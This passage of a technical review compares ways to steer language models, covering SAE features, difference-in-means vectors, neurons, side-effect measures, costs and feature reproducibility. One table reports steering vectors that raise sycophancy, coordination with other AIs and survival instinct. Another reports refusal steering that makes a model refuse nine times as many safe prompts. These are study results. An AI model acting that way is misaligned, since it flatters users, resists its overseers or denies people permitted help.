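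The prompt baseline added the description to the end of the request. It matched or beat Auto Steer on most behaviours and left coherence unchanged, while Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. Combining the two methods gave the strongest behaviour, especially for humour and imagination, but the coherence loss remained. With Auto Steer set to make a story about a magical forest more creative, the model wrote "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas" and continued in the same way.

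Part of the problem was how Auto Steer chose features and strengths. In another version, a language model picked three of the ten features that best matched the description and set a strength for each. On the 70B model, this version beat Auto Steer on both ratings. The exact numbers don't mean much, because the test had a single judge and only 300 replies per method and model, and Goodfire has since changed its software. But the pattern matches the larger comparisons of prompts with features.

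### Does CorrSteer have fewer side effects than fine-tuning?

The most optimistic claim about side effects comes from Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, an earlier method from the team behind Control Reinforcement Learning. It has three steps:

1. Let the model answer a few thousand questions and record how strongly each feature was active while it wrote. Mark each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not.
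2. Compute the correlation between each feature's strength and the marks. Take the feature with the highest positive correlation at each layer.
3. Add each chosen feature's direction while the model writes, multiplied by the feature's average strength on correct answers.

This version is called CorrSteer-A. CorrSteer-P then drops any feature that doesn't improve results on a validation set, and CorrSteer-S uses only the best feature across all layers.

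To measure damage, Cho and colleagues define a side effect ratio:

SER = correct answers that became wrong / (correct answers that became wrong + wrong answers that became correct)

On MMLU, CorrSteer-A turned 182 of Gemma 2 2B's correct answers wrong and corrected 697 wrong ones, so its SER is 182 / 879, or 0.21. Fine-tuning turned 1,108 correct answers wrong and corrected 1,616, for an SER of 0.41. The two methods ended with almost the same accuracy (55.5% and 55.8%). If anything, the ratio understates the difference, because fine-tuning turned about six times as many correct answers wrong for about the same gain.

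The paper says that CorrSteer keeps a lower SER across all tasks, but its results don't support this. Cho and colleagues ran fine-tuning on only three of the eight tasks:

| Task | CorrSteer-S | CorrSteer-P | CorrSteer-A | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The project page, *CorrSteer* (2025), makes a more limited claim, that only one version, CorrSteer-P, had a lower SER than fine-tuning on all three tasks. That lead is clear only on MMLU. On GSM8K, CorrSteer-P's SER varied by about 0.10 between runs, more than its lead of 0.06. An SER above 0.5 means that a method broke more answers than it fixed, as every method in the table did on GSM8K. On MMLU-Pro, fine-tuning raised accuracy by about five points, while no version of CorrSteer raised it by more than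 about half a point.

SER also measures a different kind of damage from the one O'Brien and colleagues found. It counts answers that got worse on the task the features were chosen for, so it can't show whether steering for one purpose harms another. A sweep of steering strengths gives better evidence. Here the features come from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and a strength of 1 is the default:

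| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

Steering at the default strength barely changed the model's MMLU score, a much better result than O'Brien and colleagues got. But it made the model refuse nine times as many safe prompts, even though the paper says such refusals stay low.

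The last row shows why MMLU alone is a poor test of quality. At double strength, refusals drop sharply because the model becomes incoherent, yet MMLU falls by only about two points. MMLU answers are single letters, and a model can still pick the right one when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph, so developers who steer tone also need to test whole replies.

Steering the wrong features can do far more harm. When Cho and colleagues steered one random feature per layer, MMLU accuracy fell to 6%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer letter.

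### Can side effects be predicted?

Testing every candidate feature on whole replies is slow, so a cheap warning would be useful. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* tries to provide one. It looks at 300 features in each of four models and measures two things when a feature is turned up:

- **Consistency:** whether the feature changes the next-token logits in the same way in different contexts.
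- **Spread:** how many features at a later layer change noticeably.

The predictors can be measured without steering the model. They include how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, how often the feature is active, which other features tend to be active with it, and how strongly its direction affects the logits, as estimated by the logit lens. These predictors should work because a small push moves a later feature roughly in proportion to how closely the push aligns with that feature's gradient, as in the gradient method of Guo and colleagues. A direction that overlaps with many others is therefore likely to move many later features too.

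A regression on these properties ranked unseen features, and the table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured orders (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance). The last column compares, on new text, features predicted to be clean with features predicted to be messy.

| Model | Spread | Consistency | Where the clean features did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.56 | 0.55 | both measures |
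| Pythia 70M | 0.61 | 0.59 | consistency only |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.38 | 0.40 | spread only, by 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.45 | spread only, by 26% |

In the last column, spread is relative to the size of the feature's effect on the logits. The forecasts are good enough to shorten a list of candidates, at least on Llama, but they can fail when the SAE changes. With a larger SAE for the same Llama model, the clean features no longer had a smaller spread, although some were more consistent.

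The forecasts also don't cover damage that users would notice, such as lost coherence, needless refusals or wrong answers, because the study doesn't generate replies. It steers only the last token of short Wikipedia passages and measures the effect on logits and later features. The forecasts can estimate whether steering a feature will disturb many others, but not whether those others matter.

The main tests also use a steering strength of 1, far below what was needed in the Eiffel Tower replication on Llama 3.1 8B. On GPT-2, the clean features' advantage in spread had faded by a strength of 2, so these forecasts may not hold at the strengths people use in practice.

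### What a developer needs before steering

Feature steering requires access to the model's activations, which in practice usually means running an open model on one's own hardware. This is expensive for a large model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used four H100 GPUs to run Llama 3.3 70B, which took up about 142 GB of GPU memory before any steering.

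The second is an SAE trained for that model and layer. SAEs for a base model often work on its chat version, but a new generation of the model needs new ones. A prompt is much easier to move to a new model, since the developer can copy the text and adjust it.

The developer must then find a feature and a strength. CorrSteer is quick if the developer already has questions with known answers. The whole process took about nine minutes for 4,000 examples on one consumer GPU. It can work with 100 examples, but Cho and colleagues recommend 4,000 for stable results. Tone has no correct answers, so a person or an LLM judge would have to score the replies first. Finding the strength requires generating more replies. *AxBench* tried 14 strengths on five instructions for each concept, which means generating and judging 70 replies per concept.

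Prompts also take work to set up. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) points out that a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the prompts in *AxBench*, and that speed measurements leave this step out. Still, one request to a model is little work compared with searching through thousands of features.

### Work per token

Addition needs only the features' directions, so once the strengths are set, the software can combine the scaled directions into one vector in advance. Steering 100 features then takes the same time per token as steering one. Assogba and colleagues timed steering with a precomputed vector and with the full SAE on four models. Adding the vector took 0.07 to 0.08 milliseconds per token, and running the full SAE took 0.9 to 2.2. Over a 500-token reply, the full SAE adds about a second at most, and the precomputed vector adds about 0.04 seconds.

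Clamping can't use this shortcut because the change it makes varies from token to token, so the software has to run at least part of the encoder for each token. This is another reason to prefer addition.

On a large model, even the small slowdown from steering disappears. Llama 3.3 70B took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without a dense steering vector, and the differences between methods were measurement noise. An SAE feature's direction is a vector of the same length, so adding it should take the same time. The test handled one conversation at a time, whereas a busy server processes many together. If each user has chosen a different tone, the server must also match the right vector to each conversation.

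A prompt takes more computing than a steering vector, but usually not much compared with generating the reply. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a 100-token instruction takes an 8-billion-parameter model about 1.6 trillion operations. Adding a vector of 4,096 numbers to each token of a 500-token reply takes about two million. Generating that reply takes about five times as many operations as processing the prompt, and the model processes all 100 prompt tokens at once. A server can also store the result for a fixed prompt and reuse it in every conversation.

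The prompt also takes up part of the context, the limited text a model can process at once. A hundred tokens hardly matter in a context of 100,000. Several pages of sample replies matter more, because the model has to attend to them at every step. A vector takes up no context, however many examples were used to make it.

### Can developers buy feature steering?

Goodfire used to offer feature steering as a service. Its November 2024 blog post, *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, presented steering as an addition to prompts that would often make fine-tuning unnecessary. The post described the method as "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning" and said that changing a feature was as easy as testing a new prompt. According to a notice added in February 2026, the company has deprecated its SAE demo and the API that let customers' software use the service.

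The post's only measurement is a chart of how the average length of replies changed as Goodfire steered for conciseness. The chart supports the post's claim that steering gives continuous control, which is convenient for something like a warmth slider. But the post doesn't compare steering with a prompt that asks for a set number of words, or report whether the shorter replies were still good. It also claims, without testing it, that engineers can create a brand's voice in minutes instead of months. The closest thing to a test of that claim is the Auto Steer results, which showed a loss of coherence.

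Goodfire also reported that its customers preferred prompts to fine-tuning because they wanted to move quickly to newer models. This is a good argument against fine-tuning, and it also applies to feature steering, because each new model needs its own SAE and a new search for features.

Goodfire now sells a platform called Silico, which was on its site by September 2026, when the company published *Models know when they're reward hacking*. Silico has a version for language models, but that alone doesn't mean customers can steer a hosted model with it.

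Free demonstrations still let people try features in a browser (Neuronpedia) and steer a model layer by layer (the *CorrSteer* page). These help developers find out what a feature does before setting anything up, but a company couldn't safely build a product on them. The usual commercial interfaces return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations that a customer can edit. For now, developers who want to steer features in a product will probably have to run an open model.

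## Does the steering direction have to come from a sparse autoencoder?

No, the formula x′ = x + αd works with any direction d, including a difference between two average activations, a vector trained on examples or the output direction of a single neuron. These alternatives often steer a model about as well as an SAE feature, and most of them don't require an SAE trained for the model.

In the worked example of a formal tone, the developer wrote 200 pairs of messages to find candidate SAE features. The developer could have used the same messages to compute a difference-in-means vector directly, by subtracting the average activation of the casual messages from that of the formal ones. Such vectors also scored somewhat higher than SAE features on *AxBench*. If a simpler direction steers as well, an SAE is worth using only if it helps people find a direction or understand it.

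### SAE features against differences in means

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared the two methods on Gemma 2 models, using one SAE feature at a time. To choose a feature, Xie listed those most active at the end of prompts that included an instruction, then dropped any that were just as prominent without the instruction, such as features for punctuation.

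The first tests were about format. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B had to write in JSON (a structured data format), in lower case or in capitals. In the steered runs, the prompt didn't ask for the format:

| Format | Instruction, no steering | Difference-in-means | Best SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | – | 97.6% | 43.9% |
| Lower case | 80.0% | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| Capitals | 70.1% | 65.5% | 81.6% |

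Neither method was better overall. The labels were again a poor guide, since the feature that produced capitals was labelled as responding to rules and conditions in user agreements. Xie couldn't find a usable feature for a fourth task, which was to include a particular word, because nearly the same features were active with and without the instruction.

The other tests used maths problems and the base models. A constant push made the model write "Since Since Since", so Xie reduced the strength as the answer went on:

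αₜ = α / (1 + 0.5t)³

Here t is the number of tokens written so far. If α is 400, the push is 400 at the first token, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth, so it acts almost entirely on the opening words. The table shows how often the right answer appeared somewhere in the reply. GSM8K and SVAMP are sets of word problems.

| Method | 2B, GSM8K | 9B, GSM8K | 9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.4% | 64.7% |
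| Difference-in-means | 13.0% | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| Adding "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | 16.4% | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| SAE feature | 18.9% | 52.2% | 70.8% |
| Adding "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 18.4% | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 69.7% | 80.6% |

Steering with the feature gave almost the same results as adding one guiding word to the prompt, and on the larger model the difference-in-means vector did too. Xie concludes that SAE features do better at maths, which is true of most of the problem sets but not of GSM8K on the larger model. The methods may differ mainly in which opening word they favour. "First" helps a lot on GSM8K and hurts on SVAMP, and so does the difference-in-means vector. The best decay rate also differed between the two sets, and the table gives the feature's score on the 9B model at the better rate for each.

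An opening word can start a chain of reasoning, but a warm tone has to last for the whole reply. The format tests are therefore the better guide to tone, because they used constant steering. In those tests, which of the two methods worked better depended on the target.

### Using an SAE to clean a dense vector

A developer can also combine an SAE with a difference-in-means vector. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SDCV, a method that tries to remove the parts of the vector unrelated to the target, such as differences in topic between the two sets of examples. SDCV encodes each example with an SAE, keeps the k features whose average strengths differ most between the two sets, and zeroes the rest. It then decodes the result, adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, and subtracts one set's average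 from the other's as usual.

Some algebra shows what this does. Let Δᵢ be the difference in feature i's average strength and dᵢ its direction. The original vector v is the sum of all the Δᵢdᵢ plus the difference in average error, so the cleaned vector is

v′ = v − (the sum of Δᵢdᵢ over the discarded features)

The discarded features have the smallest differences, so v′ may stay close to v unless many small terms add up. The vector v′ also keeps whatever the SAE doesn't capture. With k between 1,000 and 10,000 on Llama 3.1 8B, the result is not a short list of readable features.

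Zhao and colleagues tested the vectors on six behaviours with 50 prompts each. The success rate is the rise in the share of replies that show the behaviour. They tried four values of k, and the last column averages the four:

| Behaviour | Difference-in-means | SDCV, best k | SDCV, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 16% | 26% | 22.5% |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 38% | 46% | 40.5% |
| Refusal | 34% | 32% | 29% |
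| Survival instinct | 14% | 22% | 19% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 14% | 18% | 13.5% |
| All six | 19.7% | 25.7% | 21.8% |

With the best k for each behaviour, cleaning adds six percentage points. But a developer doesn't know the best k in advance, and the average gain over all four values is two points, or one reply in 50. Zhao and colleagues also put the discarded features back at increasing strength, and steering generally got worse. This shows that a large amount of irrelevant material does harm, but it doesn't show that the ordinary amount does.

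*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a very small SAE on steering vectors instead of activations, then filters the 16 directions the SAE finds. As a check, it applies the same filter to 16 randomly chosen steering vectors. The random vectors that passed still beat difference-in-means in five of the seven settings where any passed, so the filter explains part of the gain. The SAE also contributed, since 36 of its directions passed in total, compared with only 13 of the random vectors.

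### Steering with neurons

The model's own weights contain directions too. Besides attention, each layer has a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). A neuron computes one number, a, for each token and adds a · w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. So a neuron already has the strength and direction that an SAE has to learn for each feature, and software can steer with w just as it does with d. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, 12,288 in each layer.

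Many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, but this matters less for steering because w is the same whatever activates the neuron. A w that itself mixes unrelated concepts would matter more, but Shone and Dunlap found that this is rare. They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model.

Several studies from 2026 support the return to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons it takes to account for a behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents…" and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by their influence on that preference, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activation. About 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost perfectly, roughly the same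 as the number of features needed from SAEs trained on the same layers' MLP outputs.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already added together. Measuring each neuron before that step made the necessary set about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating influence eliminated the remaining difference. Arora and colleagues also changed the model's answers to two-step questions, from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, by steering small groups of neurons. These answers are single words, so the results are only indirect evidence about tone.

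*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study, examined a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a few strong activations. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge used them to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and none of these results concerns steering. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function.

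*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on steering. They chose neurons by reading what activates each one and what it adds to the output, using either an AI agent or a simple similarity search. The chosen neurons' vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods, without a dictionary or labelled examples. Trained methods vary widely in performance, though. On AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored more than three times as high as SAE features, so matching ReFT-r1 would be a much stronger result than matching SAE features.

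The *Neuron Persona Library*, a public website, shows that changing a single neuron can change how a model describes itself. Every neuron in Qwen3-8B was turned up and then down, one at a time, and the model was asked "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when one neuron in layer 7 was turned up.

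The pushes were very strong. Each started at 1.25 times the typical length of an activation and was weakened, to as little as half that length, until the reply was coherent. The best setting in the Eiffel Tower replication was also about half the typical length. The library's method doesn't include random directions for comparison, so some of these personas may come from the size of the push rather than from what the neuron does. The method also tested each neuron on only one question, and Claude Haiku labelled the replies without human checks.

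### Is a feature really a dial?

A designer who offers a slider for warmth assumes that moving it further makes the text warmer, and that using it with a second slider gives the text both qualities. Hewitt (2026) tests both assumptions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, calling them intensity as scaling and composition as addition.

In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train one vector that steers a model for four tasks, one of them negative sentiment. Each task has its own steering strength, and at that strength the vector steers for that task alone. In the second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but their sum steered for a third, unrelated task.

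Later layers can do this because they aren't linear. Suppose three neurons read the steering strength α, and the next layer combines them like this:

max(0, α − 2) − 2 · max(0, α − 3) + max(0, α − 4)

The result is 0 at strengths up to 2, 1 at a strength of 3, and 0 again from 4 upwards, so whatever it controls happens only around 3. Other neurons could respond to the same vector around 6 or 9. Similarly, max(0, α₁ + α₂ − 1) is 0 with either of two vectors alone at a strength of 1, but 1 with both at that strength. A real model contains a huge number of such combinations, and Hewitt's training searched for directions that exploit them.

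Hewitt anticipates the objection that nobody would find such a vector by accident. He sees no reason to call SAE features or differences in means more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent, which tend to steer better, and he invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely. He also accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

The experiments show that a direction's effect doesn't always grow steadily with steering strength, but they don't show how often ordinary SAE features have this problem. Zhang, Wang and Su's personality features did have steady effects, but only because the researchers had kept the features that behaved this way. In CorrSteer, refusals rose with strength and then collapsed. Steering also often pushes a feature to several times its usual maximum, where there is even less reason to expect a steady effect.

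A developer therefore needs to test a warmth slider at every setting users can reach, not just the two ends. Combinations of features also need their own tests, even if each feature works alone.

### Do SAEs find the same features twice?

If a different random start gave a completely different list of features, a feature's label would reflect the SAE more than the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random starts, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with the popular TopK design were more sensitive to the random start than SAEs with an older design. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues against treating SAE features as a model's basic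 units.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a model builds each activation from a few "atoms" in a large fixed set. Under some further conditions, they prove that an SAE too small to learn every atom still learns the most common ones, and that larger SAEs also learn rarer ones. They explain the idea with a street that always has a tree by the pavement. One word could describe the pair, but describing a tree in a field would then take a second word to cancel the pavement, so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better when the scenes vary.

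The theory makes three predictions, which they tested with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features:

- **Size:** about 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,000 features had a match in all five larger sizes.
- **Data:** SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. Principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions, mostly shared none and never more than 15%.
- **Splitting:** in some cases, a broad feature disappeared as the SAE grew, then returned in an even larger SAE alongside its narrower versions.

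These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Seventy per cent of 4,000 features is 2,800, which is about 2% of an SAE with 131,000. The most common features could recur in every run while most of the rare ones changed. That would help with controlling tone, because qualities like formality are common in text, and a broad "warm" feature might reappear in a large enough SAE. But Peng and colleagues used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers and don't write replies, so nobody yet knows whether the stable features steer well.

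In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) suggest that some of the stability comes from features that nearly copy single neurons. They studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. In one transcoder with about 32,000 features, some 8,100 matched a neuron, and 94% of those appeared again after training from another random start, compared with only about 9% of the remaining features. In such cases, training partly recovers directions that were already in the weights. Most SAEs used for steering read the residual stream, where every layer's output is mixed together, so the share of copies there could be quite different.

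Reproducibility also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested three language models and four SAE designs, and found that matches between individual features from different runs kept improving with more data, but at a different pace from measures of SAE performance. An SAE trained on little data could therefore reconstruct activations well while containing features that another run wouldn't find.

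### What an SAE still offers

An SAE provides a searchable list of concepts without needing labelled examples. A developer who can't say exactly what is wrong with a model's tone can browse the features active on a bad reply and find candidates that nobody would have thought to write examples for. A difference-in-means vector doesn't allow this, because someone has to choose the contrast first. Developers can now search neurons in much the same way, since researchers can label those automatically too.

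The SAE's list of features does seem better for narrow targets. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to 1,500 particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron in ordinary models almost never was. Dense vectors also did worst on exact wording in SteerEval. This advantage matters less for a broad quality like warmth.

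Steering with one feature or one neuron also leaves a clear record of what the developer changed and by how much. A reviewer can start from that record even if the label doesn't match the effect. A dense vector is thousands of unlabelled numbers, and using an SAE to interpret it can be misleading. The vector doesn't look like the activations the SAE was trained on. It may also point away from some concepts, and an encoder that never outputs negative strengths can't represent that.

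Newer tools can interpret such vectors in other ways. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an activation in words. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write texts that strongly activate any given direction. The model identified the concepts behind steering vectors about as well as natural language autoencoders did, and its texts activated 89% of the SAE features held out from its training. Running a text through the original model shows whether it activates the direction, while a description in words is harder to check. Like an SAE's labels, though, these texts show what activates a direction, not how the direction affects the output. The tool also has to be trained before use, as an SAE does.

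There may also be fewer new SAEs. Google DeepMind had already given basic SAE research a lower priority, and Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar move on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on breaking models down into interpretable components, but over the past year it has shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety soon. Developers who rely on published SAEs may have to wait longer for one that fits a new model, whereas an open model's neurons are available as soon as it is released.
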